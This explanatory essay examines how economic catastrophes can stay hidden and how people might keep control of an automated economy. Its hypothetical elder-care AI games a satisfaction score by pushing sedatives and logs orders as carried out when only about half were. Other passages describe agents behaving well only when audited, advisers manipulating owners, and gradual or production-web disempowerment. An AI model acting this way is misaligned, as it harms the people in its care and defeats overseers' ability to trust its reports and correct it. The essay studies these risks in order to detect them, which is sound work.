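Scientists knew about the problem long before the collapse. A 1975 study by Pope and Garrod, cited by MacCall, found that catchability rose as the stock shrank in three northwest Atlantic cod fisheries. Pinhorn, of Canada's fisheries department, concluded in *Catchability in Some of the Major Groundfish Fisheries off the East Coast* that better technology had caused the rise in catchability in the mid-1970s, and found no sign that it depended on the abundance of fish. On either explanation, a steady catch rate was poor evidence that the stock wasn't shrinking.

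Inshore fishermen saw the decline more directly. Many of them used traps fixed near the coast, so they could not follow the cod to the last good grounds, and their catches fell in the 1980s. They hired biologists, who reported in 1986 that the government was overestimating the stock. Government scientists sharply lowered their own estimate in 1989, but ministers cut the catch limit by much less than the scientists advised. Canada banned the fishery in July 1992, only after research surveys in 1991 and 1992 found very few cod. More than 30,000 people lost their work, and commercial fishing for northern cod did not officially resume until 2024.

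### Mortgage ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of mortgages and sold securities that paid out of the borrowers' repayments. Credit rating agencies gave most of these securities, by value, their top grade of AAA, which is meant for investments very unlikely to lose money. Many lenders were giving mortgages to people who could afford them only if house prices kept rising. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2009) found that the ratings contained useful information about risk but became progressively less conservative between 2005 and 2007, as the market peaked.

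The agencies relied on similar statistical models, which underestimated how likely borrowers across the country were to default together. Suppose a security draws on ten regional pools of mortgages, each with a 5% chance of failing, and its holders lose money if at least three fail. If the pools fail independently, the chance of a loss is about 1.2%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that house prices fall nationwide, and each pool has a 50% chance of failing if they do and a 2.6% chance if they don't. Each pool still has a 5% chance of failing overall, so an analyst who checked the pools one at a time would not find the error, but the chance of a loss on the security rises to 4.9%.

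Banks that created the securities could also design them around the ratings. They knew roughly how the rating models worked, so they could adjust a bundle until it just qualified for AAA. If two bundles had the same score, a bank would prefer the one with cheaper loans, which were often cheaper because of a risk that the model didn't capture. Banks could also choose whichever agency gave the most generous rating. In December 2005 the agency S&P updated its criteria and warned that it might downgrade securities from 18 deals. Only S&P had rated 14 of those deals, and NBER's *The Credit Rating Crisis* treats this as a sign that their issuers may have shopped for a rating. Shopping can be only part of the explanation, because most securities had ratings from two or three agencies.

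Some people had seen the loans themselves. Banks hired Clayton Holdings to check samples of mortgages before buying them. In 2006 and early 2007, 28% of the loans it reviewed failed to meet the lenders' own guidelines, and banks accepted 39% of those anyway. A few investors read the details of the loans and bet against them. But most people who worked with the securities seem to have believed in them. Fan and colleagues cite a study that found that Wall Street employees in the industry kept buying homes for themselves at the peak of the bubble, which they would probably not have done if they had expected prices to crash.

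Missed mortgage payments began to rise in 2006, and the rating agencies downgraded hundreds of securities in July 2007, two or three years after lending standards started to slip. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by the US Congress, found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) lists about $520 billion of losses that banks, insurers and asset managers around the world had recorded on mortgage securities and related investments.

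The ratings were less bad than the 83% suggests, however, because a downgraded security does not always lose money. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig later found that AAA mortgage securities had lost only 2.3% of their value on average by the end of 2013. Losses were much heavier on products that banks had built by bundling the riskier slices of mortgage securities and getting the bundle rated AAA. These products depended most on the assumption that defaults would not happen together.

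### Four causes of misleading figures

False reporting explains most of what went wrong in China. Correct figures existed, and some statisticians had probably kept them as instructed. Until 1957, county statisticians were free to check suspicious reports, and the system worked fairly well. The central government could have learned the truth earlier if it had restored those checks and stopped punishing people for reporting bad news.

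In Newfoundland, the main problem was that the catch rate responded too little to changes in the fish stock. It would have been a poor guide to the stock even if every trawler captain had reported his catch to the kilogram. More catch reports would have made the wrong estimate look more precise without correcting it.

Investors who insisted on ratings from three agencies thought they were being careful, but they got little extra protection if all three agencies' models underestimated the same risk. Using several AI checkers likewise adds little protection if they all miss the same errors.

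Tuning to the measure is an example of Goodhart's law, and people can do it without lying. The Soviet factory did make the 120-rouble lamp, and the bank's mortgages did meet the model's test for AAA. The agencies would have been wrong about defaults even if nobody had exploited the mistake, but banks made it far more costly by putting together the products for which the model's ratings were most wrong.

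The causes often occur together. Chinese officials, for example, sometimes reported the yield from a specially tended demonstration plot as the average for all their land, which is partly tuning and partly a lie. The distinction still matters for automation because an honest AI agent could mislead people in any of the three ways other than lying, though people who worry about AI agents often imagine them falsifying reports.

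### Where the comparison with automation fails

In all four cases, some people nearby could see the truth. Villagers saw empty granaries, Soviet shoppers saw empty shelves, inshore fishermen saw empty traps and Clayton's reviewers saw bad loans. Mao's bodyguards, who came from farming villages, could find out about the famine by going home. Farms, boats and banks run by AI agents would have fewer such witnesses because fewer people would work there.

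These witnesses had limited effect. Officials intercepted the villagers' letters, the Canadian government kept catch limits high despite the fishermen's warnings, and banks bought many of the loans that their own reviewers had rejected. A research survey finally exposed the problem in Newfoundland, and a rise in missed payments exposed the one in the mortgage market. Machines could collect both kinds of data, probably faster than people did.

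People in a highly automated economy would still eat, pay rent and fall ill, so they would almost certainly notice a famine. They would be much more likely to miss a slow harm, such as salt building up in a farm's groundwater.

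## How could a hidden economic catastrophe be found?

A hidden catastrophe is a severe, lasting loss that the usual indicators do not show in time to act. Salt building up in groundwater would be one if it permanently ruined a region's water and nobody saw it coming. Whether a loss fits this definition depends on who is looking, what instruments they have and how much time is left.

China's famine was hidden from foreign observers, but the starving villagers knew about it. Similarly, a farm's account book doesn't show the salt in its groundwater, but a well test would. The test also has to come early enough for people to act on the result. If the groundwater will become unusable in ten years and a replacement pipeline takes four years to build, a test in year five leaves enough time to build it. An equally accurate test in year seven is too late, because only three years remain.

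Anyone who claims that there is a hidden catastrophe in an economy should say who can't see it, which measurements don't show it, and when it will be too late to act, because otherwise nobody can check the claim.

### Why a loss might stay hidden

Some losses appear in existing records that nobody has examined. In 2015 the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton examined death certificates already on file and reported that death rates among middle-aged white Americans had risen since the late 1990s, largely because of drugs, alcohol and suicide. The US economy had grown over the same period, and death rates in comparable countries had fallen. Later analysis showed that part of the rise came from ageing within the group, but the contrast with other countries remained.

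Other losses don't show up in any measure now in use. For example, payroll and price records don't show how many of a company's employees could still run its machines by hand. A government would have to test the employees to find out.

People can also measure a loss accurately but too late. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, usually appears decades after a worker breathes in the fibres, when nobody can undo the exposure. *What failure looks like* describes how this might happen with AI. In its scenario, people fix small failures so well that they never see a medium-sized one, and they come to depend on AI systems so heavily that they could not recover if many failed at once. A long record without serious accidents would then be poor evidence of safety.

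### Could a loss be impossible to detect?

Some losses may also be impossible to detect with any test. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, discusses the hundred million pigs slaughtered each year in the United States. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a person, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, this slaughter is comparable to killing a million people. Farm statistics give the number of pigs, but no instrument measures how conscious a pig is.

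A factual claim can, it seems, be meaningful even if people could never actually test it, although some philosophers have held that a claim with no possible test is meaningless. The number of dinosaurs alive at noon on a particular day was either odd or even, though nobody will ever find out which. Similarly, an animal's suffering could be real even if people never found a way to measure it. A loss that would make no difference to anyone's experience, including the victim's, is harder to make sense of and would hardly count as economic.

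An undetectable loss is also no argument against automation in particular, because a critic could just as easily claim that one existed in a village of subsistence farmers. But people can still prepare for mistakes they have not identified. Williams imagines someone who is 95% sure of each of 15 independent beliefs, such as that the country's prisons are not a moral catastrophe. The chance that all 15 are right is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. If the beliefs were not independent, the chance could be anywhere from 25%, if no two mistakes could occur together, to 95%, if the mistakes could only occur all together.

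Williams writes about moral wrongs, but the arithmetic applies to any list of unlikely disasters. He recommends saving resources, staying flexible enough to change policies quickly, and treating research that could expose society's mistakes as urgent. These precautions could help even with a mistake that nobody has thought of yet, but if nobody ever discovers it, they can help only by chance.

### What could go wrong while incomes rise

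At least five kinds of loss could stay hidden in an economy where people were getting richer:

- People could use up something they don't measure, such as clean groundwater or the skills needed to check machines. GDP might even rise as they did so, because it counts the output but doesn't subtract what they used up.
- Owners and officials could lose control but keep their titles. *What failure looks like* distinguishes wealth on paper from effective control over resources. It imagines investors who try to use their profits to change the world, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.
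- People could miss a much better outcome. At 2% growth, income doubles in 35 years, while at 4% it almost quadruples. Someone whose income had doubled might never suspect that it could have quadrupled. Whether a missed gain counts as a catastrophe is debatable, but a missed cure for a common disease could cost millions of lives.
- Harm could fall on those who can't report it, such as infants, animals, people with severe dementia and people not yet born.
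- AI systems could manipulate what people believe about their own situation. A police force could create a false sense of security, for example, and people would then tell a survey that they felt safe.

A real catastrophe would presumably hurt people, and they seem likely to notice. This is a good reason to doubt any story in which most people go hungry while economic figures look good. It also suggests that visiting people and asking how they are would be a cheap way to look for trouble.

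But victims may feel a harm without recognizing its cause or knowing that others share it. Each family with a sick child might think it had been unlucky, even though a map of all the cases would point to one contaminated well. People also don't miss a cure that nobody invented, and a voter who has lost the power to change a policy may not notice until she tries. The objection is therefore much stronger for sudden poverty than for lost control or missed gains.

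### Seven ways to look

The evidence for these methods comes from settings with little or no AI, such as schools, lakes and past stock markets.

| Method | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Physical balances | Goods, materials or energy missing from the accounts | Harm that uses no unusual amount of anything |
| Mortality, height and health | Bodily harm, even from an unknown cause | Lost control and missed gains |
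| Independent proxies | False or inflated reports | Anything that doesn't affect the proxy |
| Random audits by people | Common faults, including unexpected ones | Rare faults and faults that auditors can't recognize |
| Withheld indicators | Effort directed at the published target | Harm that none of the indicators covers |
| Small reversible orders | Controls that no longer work | Systems that resist only large orders |
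| Statistical signs of collapse | Some gradual losses of stability | Sudden shocks and many slow declines |

### Counting materials and bodies

Matter does not vanish, so whatever enters a factory must leave it, stay there or go to waste. An investigator can therefore calculate

unexplained amount = received − used − added to stock

Suppose an AI manager reports that a bakery received 100 tonnes of flour, used 80 in bread and added 10 to its stock. The other 10 tonnes may have been spilled, stolen or baked into bread sold off the books. An investigator can find this gap without understanding how the manager makes decisions. Investigators could check electricity use in the same way. If a data centre draws 500 megawatts and its declared work accounts for only 400, they should ask what the other 100 are used for.

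Balances work less well when the quantities are large, because a small percentage error can hide a large loss. A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, with a measurement error of 1%, could lose 80 kg without anyone being sure, and the International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that 8 kg could be enough for a bomb. Balances also can't be used to distinguish good advice from bad, because an AI adviser that talks people into ruinous loans uses about as much electricity as an honest one.

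Health records can reveal harm whose cause nobody has guessed. Military records suggest that American men born around 1860 were two or three centimetres shorter than those born around 1830, although average incomes had grown. Height depends partly on food and disease in childhood, so living conditions may have got worse for many people. Some economists reply that healthy men had better jobs available in a growing economy, so fewer of them enlisted. Height data also reveal harm slowly, because a child harmed at two reaches full height more than a decade later.

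Deaths give a faster signal, but only if officials are free to count them. In 1937 a Soviet census found about 162 million people, millions fewer than the government expected, partly because of the famine of 1932 and 1933. The government suppressed the results and executed the officials in charge. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates* cites this as an extreme example of political pressure on statistics.

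### Night lights and reported growth

The institute's article summarizes a study of the same name by the economist Luis Martinez (2022). Cities and towns usually look brighter from space at night as an economy grows, and most governments can't suppress satellite records of this light. Martinez compared those records with the GDP that governments reported for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. He classified the countries by Freedom House's index of political freedom.

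The comparison relies on an elasticity, the percentage growth in GDP that goes with 1% growth in light. Suppose GDP in democracies typically grows 3% when lights brighten by 10%, an elasticity of 0.3. If autocracies report about 4% growth for the same increase in light, either their economies use light differently or their governments exaggerate growth.

Martinez found that the elasticity was larger in more authoritarian countries, and that differences in economic structure and level of development did not explain this. He estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so an autocracy whose economy grew 2% in a year would report 2.7%. Over 21 years, it would report total growth of 75% when the economy had actually grown 52%.

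Two other patterns suggest deliberate exaggeration. In a *Q&A* with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez says that the extra growth appears in public investment and government consumption, which outsiders can't easily verify. It does not appear in foreign trade, which other countries also record. An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates* (2018), reports that the gap was larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth and before elections.

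*Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth* also compares reported growth with night lights, and argues that authoritarian governments overstate their growth. It adds less support than a study using a different proxy would, because any fault in the satellite data could affect both results. The 35% figure is an average, so it can't show that a particular government lied in a particular year.

Night lights are a limited guide to how people live. *Economic Development in Pixels* (Huber and Mayoral, 2024) addresses this by using machine learning to estimate consumption and poverty in sub-Saharan Africa for squares 10 kilometres across. Automation could make lights even less useful, because robots can work in the dark and output could grow without the country getting brighter. An economist who overlooked this might accuse an honest government of inflating its figures.

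AI could make it cheaper to compare several independent records. In the United Nations University's *AI Makes It Hard to Hide and Harder to Stay Safe* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala gives the example of a used car, whose service history, insurance records and sensor readings might together reveal damage the seller hasn't mentioned. But he warns that "The metric is not the mission." A lender's AI might reduce defaults by turning away people from groups that were poor in the past. Even accurate records of defaults would not show who had been wrongly refused a loan.

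### The arithmetic of random audits

An auditor who examines cases chosen at random can find problems that nobody thought to measure. If a fraction *p* of an AI agent's decisions are faulty and the auditor checks *n* of them, the chance that she finds no faults is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 1%, the chance that 300 random audits find no failures is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An auditor who finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, if n random audits find no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at this confidence level is roughly 3/n. The total number of decisions hardly matters if it is much larger than 300, so 300 audits would be enough for a million decisions or a billion.

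Rare failures take far more work to find. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 decisions, auditors must check about 30,000 decisions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At an hour per decision, this would take one person about 15 years of full-time work. Yet if agents made a billion decisions a year, the same failure rate would mean 100,000 failures a year.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognizes every failure she sees. If she recognizes only half, 300 clean audits rule out only failure rates above about 2%. If she can't recognize a certain kind of failure, no number of audits will reveal it. AI assistants could help her check more cases, but they might miss the same problems the agents miss.

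The agents also mustn't know which decisions the auditor will check, or they could behave well only in those. She can prevent this by drawing the sample after the work is finished, from a list that the agents don't control. She can also check dangerous decisions more often. If 1% of decisions could cause most of the harm, 300 audits of those decisions would let her put an upper limit on their failure rate.

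### Secret indicators and small orders

People have little reason to distort a measure that brings them no reward. In the early 1990s, Kentucky rewarded schools for higher scores on a state test. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-graders' reading scores on that test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, a very large gain, but their scores on a national test with no rewards hardly changed. Anyone who looked only at the state test would have thought that children were reading much better.

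A regulator could use the same idea by judging firms on ten published indicators and keeping another ten secret. If the published ones improved by 15% and the secret ones by 2%, the firms would probably be targeting the published indicators rather than the outcomes they are meant to measure.

Secrecy would not last, however. If the regulator fined firms whenever a secret indicator got worse, AI systems could learn from the fines what the indicator measured, so the regulator would have to keep finding new indicators. Citizens and firms would also find it hard to challenge a judgement based on secret evidence, though the regulator could publish each indicator after retiring it.

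None of these indicators would show whether people could still change what the machines do. *What failure looks like* describes a scenario in which military leaders give an order and nobody carries it out. People might discover such a problem earlier, and with less harm, by giving small, easily reversed orders. For instance, a central bank could tell AI lenders in randomly chosen districts to cut one kind of loan by 1% for a week, then ask borrowers whether the lenders had obeyed.

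The effect of a small order can be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Suppose lending in a district typically varies by 4% from week to week. If the bank compares 20 districts that received the order with 20 that didn't, the difference has a typical error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a 1% cut could easily go unnoticed. With 500 districts in each group, the error falls to about 0.25 points and the cut should be clear.

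Disobedience in such a test is more informative than obedience, because a system that would resist a large loss of influence might still obey small orders that barely reduce its influence. Hospitals face a milder version of this problem, since a backup generator that passes a half-hour test could still fail on the second day of a power cut.

### Do economies give warning before they collapse?

Some systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach collapse, which researchers call critical slowing down. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, compare such a system to a ball in a well. As the sides of the well become less steep, the ball takes longer to roll back after a push. In a simple model,

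xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + new shock

where *x* is the distance from normal. If *a* is 0.5, a disturbance of 10 shrinks to 1.25 in three periods. If *a* is 0.9, it is still 7.3. Because old disturbances last longer, they add up, and shocks of the same size produce about four times the variance. Analysts can therefore look for rising variance, or for a rising correlation between one period's value and the next, without knowing what is going wrong.

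Dakos and colleagues found that most warning signs performed well in most published case studies. But researchers often study systems they already know collapsed, so they may not see how often the same signs appear in systems that survive. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested the signs on plankton records from nine lakes, including many records with no abrupt change. Most of the signs did no better than chance, even though the researchers processed the data in ways that favoured correct predictions in the changing lakes.

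Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) found similar results in beehives. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, they analysed temperature records from five hives that collapsed after a mite infestation and five that researchers had treated for mites. They scored each warning sign by how well it separated the two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.66, and the best sign was a fall in average temperature. Ten hives are too few to rank the signs reliably, but the standard signs also performed poorly in simulations, becoming clear only after about four years of frequent measurements.

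An AI manager that keeps sales or satisfaction scores steady could hide a decline, as bees can by regulating the temperature of their hive. They keep it near 35°C in summer, so the temperature can be a poor guide to the size of the colony. In several hives, the temperature stayed steady from August to October while the colony shrank.

Warning signs have a better record in financial markets, but with many false alarms. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, studied 115 years of the Dow Jones index. They found no critical slowing down before its major crashes, but found 16 periods when variability rose strongly. Nine of these came before crashes or smaller economic crises, including all four major crashes, and seven were false alarms. The warnings came three months to five years ahead. Given that range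 and the false alarms, an official who received a warning would not have known whether or when to act.

Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) explain in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* that a system may collapse without the warning sign of slowing down if it suffers a sudden shock or if conditions change faster than it can adjust. Rapid automation might be that second kind of change. Statistical signs may justify a closer look at an economy, but they are too unreliable to show by themselves that a collapse is coming.

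### An illustration: automated elder care

In an imagined region, an AI system manages 400 homes that care for 20,000 frail old people. The government pays a bonus for satisfaction, and over three years the average score rises from 80 to 92 out of 100 while care gets worse. The system has learned to survey residents just after they hear their favourite music, and to send their families cheerful videos. It asks doctors to prescribe more sedatives, because drowsy residents complain less. Residents with severe dementia can't answer the survey, so their care doesn't affect the score.

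The first clue is that the kitchens are throwing away more food. They still receive 2,000 calories per resident each day, but waste has risen from 300 calories to 700, so residents are eating about 1,300 calories instead of 1,700. Deliveries of sedatives have risen by 40%, with no matching change in residents' diagnoses.

Deaths have also risen, from 6,000 a year to 6,300. Chance would typically move the total by only about 65, so it is unlikely to explain the rise. Nobody would notice the rise in a single home, where it amounts to less than one extra death a year. But new residents may have been frailer when they arrived, so statisticians need to compare people in similar health. They also need to include residents who died soon after moving to hospital, or the system could lower its death count by sending dying people there. Hospital records provide a separate check, and they show twice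 as many residents arriving dehydrated as before.

Nurses then visit 300 randomly chosen residents without notice. They find pressure sores on 24, or 8%, while the homes report 2%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 5% and 12%. A sample of 300 is enough because the problem is common. If an undetected fault were injuring two of the 20,000 residents, nurses would have to examine about 15,500 people to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the two.

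Inspectors have also been recording how long residents spend out of bed, without telling the homes. The average has fallen from five hours a day to three. The government then orders 100 randomly chosen homes to take residents outdoors every day for two weeks. The system's logs show that this happened 98% of the time, but visiting nurses find that it happened only about half the time. The government now knows that it can't rely on the logs or count on its orders being carried out.

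Statistical warning signs add little. The satisfaction score rises smoothly because the system is managing it. Residents might be taking longer to recover from minor infections, but a nurse who weighed them would find the problem sooner.

Even after all these checks, nobody can be sure whether a resident who can't speak is lonely or frightened, though a nurse who knows her well may be able to tell. The government also doesn't know how much better the care could have been. It could learn something by putting human managers in charge of 20 homes and assigning new residents to them by lottery. That comparison would show whether human managers provided better care, but not whether an untried third approach would be better still.

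## Can people still steer a highly automated economy?

In the imagined care region, the government found the failing homes, but the AI system carried out the government's order only about half the time. Governments usually steer an economy less directly, by changing taxes, interest rates, licences or their own purchases. People respond because they have wages to earn, property to protect or customers to keep. As a last resort, governments can shut something down. Automation could weaken the assumption behind each of these tools.

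| Tool | What it assumes | What automation could change |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Most income goes to people who live and work in the country | Most income goes to owners, who can move it abroad |
| Interest rates | Borrowers cut back when credit costs more | Automated firms earn so much on new machines that they keep borrowing |
| Licences | One person or firm is responsible and fears losing the licence | Agents from many firms cause a harm together, faster than inspectors can act |
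| Purchasing | Suppliers need the government's custom, and it can go elsewhere | A few suppliers remain, or firms sell mostly to one another |
| Shutdown | People can do the work themselves or manage without it | Nobody remembers how to do the work |

### How the usual tools could weaken

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to wages, taxed at 30%, and 40 to profits, taxed at 20%. The government collects 18 + 8 = 26. If automation moves 40 from wages to profits, it collects only 6 + 16 = 22. It can get back to 26 by raising the tax on profits to 25%, so a fall in wages need not ruin public finances. But owners can move profits abroad more easily than workers can move themselves. If a quarter of the profits leave, the rate has to rise to 33%, which gives the remaining owners more reason to move theirs. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinational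 companies to limit this, though the United States has since won an exemption for its own companies.

Higher interest rates might restrain household spending more than investment in machines. A household with a $300,000 variable-rate mortgage pays $3,000 more a year when its rate rises by one percentage point, so it spends less elsewhere. A firm that expects a 30% return on new robots will still borrow if its rate rises from 5% to 6%. To slow a boom, a central bank could raise rates further, but households would suffer first, even if investment in robots had caused the boom.

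Central banks also depend on financial markets to pass on their decisions. The bank sets a short-term rate, and traders set the long-term rates that affect mortgages and investment in factories. Brunnermeier warns that traders could exploit this by borrowing so heavily that a rate rise would cause a crisis, making the bank afraid to raise rates. Human investors can do this too, but he thinks AI traders could do it better and that officials might not recognize the trap until they were in it.

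Licences work partly because people fear the penalties for breaking the rules. A human trader who breaks a limit may lose her job or go to prison, but these penalties can't deter an AI system. Its owner can still lose the licence, which is enough if the owner controls the system and a regulator can trace the harm. Both conditions are harder to meet when agents from different firms interact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: one organization controls all the agents, several organizations agree on common rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. In each successive setting, a firm can apply fewer controls itself. For example, the ordering agents of twenty pharmacies might each follow sensible rules and still exhaust a region's insulin supply in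 an afternoon, and revoking one pharmacy's licence would not end the shortage.

A government that buys a fifth of a company's output can insist on safety terms only if it could buy from another supplier. Brunnermeier therefore wants regulators to make it easy to switch between AI suppliers, or back to an older model. He also proposes a stress test for banks in which a widely used AI model fails or its owner suddenly withdraws it.

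All these tools take time to use. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) divides the delay in governing robots into the time it takes to see a change, to respond, and to get help to the people it harms. If these took 9, 12 and 6 months and the number of robots doubled every year, there would be nearly five times as many robots by the time help arrived. Liu proposes shortening the delay by setting triggers in advance, so that a measured change automatically starts a review or releases money. Unemployment benefits already work a little like this, but they miss workers who keep their jobs and lose hours. Firms might also learn to stay just below any published trigger.

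### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people's influence over the economy, the state and culture could weaken together, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures currently give people much of what they want, though not reliably.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they can't function without people's work.
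3. If AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Problems spread from one system to another. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying, for example.
6. If all the systems drift away from what people want, people may lose the power to change course, and eventually even the means to feed themselves.

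When automation replaces workers, people can lose influence over employers and the government. Kulveit and colleagues put wages at about 60% of US GDP and consumer spending at about 70%. When a warehouse replaces a worker, it no longer has to keep her happy, and she can't go on strike. The government loses her income tax, and shops lose some of her spending. The government could pay her a benefit, but she would then depend on a government that no longer depended on her. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because people would be relying on the state to protect them just as it had less reason to.

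Governments have also needed people to enforce their decisions. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and even a dictator has to keep his police loyal. Automated police and weapons would remove this limit on government power.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, one that lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and has less need to tax its citizens. Rentier states are the closest thing to evidence for their argument, but that evidence is disputed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo covered a much longer period and found no such effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. Pensioners are another counterexample, since most do no paid work and politicians still court them. Votes can evidently protect people who don't work, at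 least in a country where most other people do.

In the milder version of the scenario, people get richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks, so the change might not feel like a loss. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues propose watching for this by measuring AI's share of GDP and how much AI systems spend without supervision. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

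### Would owners and governments keep control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay, accepts that people might stop earning wages but points out that they would still own the machines. Shareholders face no competitive pressure to give AI their shares, even when competition pushes their firm to let AI make its decisions. If AI systems did earn their own money, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people.

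The essay also argues that the most powerful people would probably keep control. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so their leaders could coordinate, and if their AI advisers were truthful, they would see the danger coming. A small group of people is therefore more likely to end up with nearly all the power. The essay roughly estimates that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either that outcome or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It adds that handing decisions to AI could be an improvement if the AI shared people's aims, and that a gradual problem gives people time to respond.

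Some of the paper's authors replied online that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives on dividends can't. They also argued that formal authority can become empty. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. A sceptic answered that the monarchy's loss of power looks more like an open struggle than a gradual slide, since Charles I fought a civil war and was executed.

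The authors' reply about government AI is harder to dismiss. If the AI serves the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever it recommends. If it serves the president personally, the country has moved towards dictatorship. The authors also doubt that leaders would coordinate. A leader might accept a deal that kept him powerful for life and let AI take over afterwards, and each leader who accepted would put pressure on the others to do the same.

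A commenter in a discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* suggests that the real disagreement is about what would happen if everyone had an AI representative loyal to them and kept control of their own assets. The commenter thinks this would largely solve the problem, and reads the piece as saying that people would lose power anyway.

The critics have the better argument about ownership, but ownership would not protect most people. The poorer half of American households own about 1% of the country's shares. They would depend on tax-funded benefits from a government that no longer needed their work. It might make little difference to them whether power went to machines or to a few thousand shareholders.

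### The production web

In a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story about firms that nobody can stop. Companies adopt software that manages staff better than managers do, and companies without it fall behind. Automated mines, builders, utilities and factories begin to trade mainly with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. People receive cheap goods and generous redundancy pay. Eventually the web uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

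In one version of the story, regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. Courts can't help much, because they judge competition cases by harm to consumers, and prices are low. When people ask their governments to shut down the web of companies, governments find they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

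Critch argues that the outcome doesn't depend on any particular firm. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different moments, and if one wanders off, the rest keep going. Likewise, if one automated firm stopped, its competitors would take its customers. He therefore wants people to reduce the competitive pressure as well as make each AI system safer.

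A commenter on the post asked when an automated firm that served its shareholders would ever act against them. Such a firm could still do harm if other firms' owners shared the damage. Suppose ten firms use the same river. Each gains $10 million by polluting it and does $30 million of damage, spread equally among the ten firms' owners. An owner who orders his obedient AI to pollute gains $10 million and bears $3 million of the damage, so he comes out $7 million ahead. If all ten do it, each gains $10 million but bears $30 million of damage, so each owner loses $20 million overall.

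A government with authority over all ten firms can solve this by banning the pollution. So the production web can arise only if firms don't serve their owners or governments can't agree on common rules, and both happen in Critch's story.

### A widening gap in understanding

Brunnermeier thinks people's ability to regulate AI depends on the gap between what AI systems understand and what society understands. Society's understanding includes what experts know, as long as other people have good reason to trust them. Asymmetric understanding, in which AI agents can predict people but people misread the agents, is therefore a matter of degree. He expects the gap to grow because AI is improving and because it can damage the trust that lets people rely on experts, for example by producing convincing fakes.

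He describes two loops that could speed this up. When people delegate more work to AI, its developers learn from the requests and improve it, so people delegate still more. When more AI agents interact, the economy becomes harder to follow, which gives people another reason to delegate.

Whether the loops run out of control depends on how fast people catch up. Suppose the loops widen the gap by 30% a year, while teaching and research narrow it by 6 units a year. A gap of 15 shrinks to 13.5 after one year and about 11.6 after two, while a gap of 25 grows to 26.5 and then about 28.5. The tipping point is a gap of 20, where the two effects cancel. Brunnermeier draws such a point in a diagram but has no data to locate it, and he lists measuring the gap as future work.

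In his more hopeful case, society's understanding dips at first and then recovers as people build new institutions. AI could help, as AlphaGo helped human players improve at Go. He doesn't conclude that people must slow AI down, because they could instead learn faster.

### Rules for markets that people don't understand

Brunnermeier's proposals share a principle, which is that regulators should rely less on understanding the traders. All of them have a cost.

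One proposal would split financial markets into separate venues, one for slow, simple orders and one for fast AI trading. If the AI venue failed, people could keep trading in the other, where they would have kept their skills in practice. But each venue would have fewer buyers and sellers, which would make trading harder on ordinary days, and a crash could still spread between the venues if the same traders used both. Since 2016, the US stock exchange IEX has used a much milder measure, delaying incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second to reduce the advantage of the fastest traders without excluding algorithms.

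Brunnermeier also prefers blunt rules to finely tuned ones. Suppose a bank must hold $2 of its own money against every $100 of safe loans and $18 against every $100 of risky ones. An AI system that finds risky loans the formula classes as safe lets the bank hold $16 less of its own money for every $100 it lends this way. A flat requirement of $10 removes that reward, but it also raises the requirement for loans that really are safe from $2 to $10. Brunnermeier concedes that blunt rules penalize good and bad risks alike. International bank rules already combine requirements that vary with risk and a minimum of 3% of a bank's total exposure, however safe it seems.

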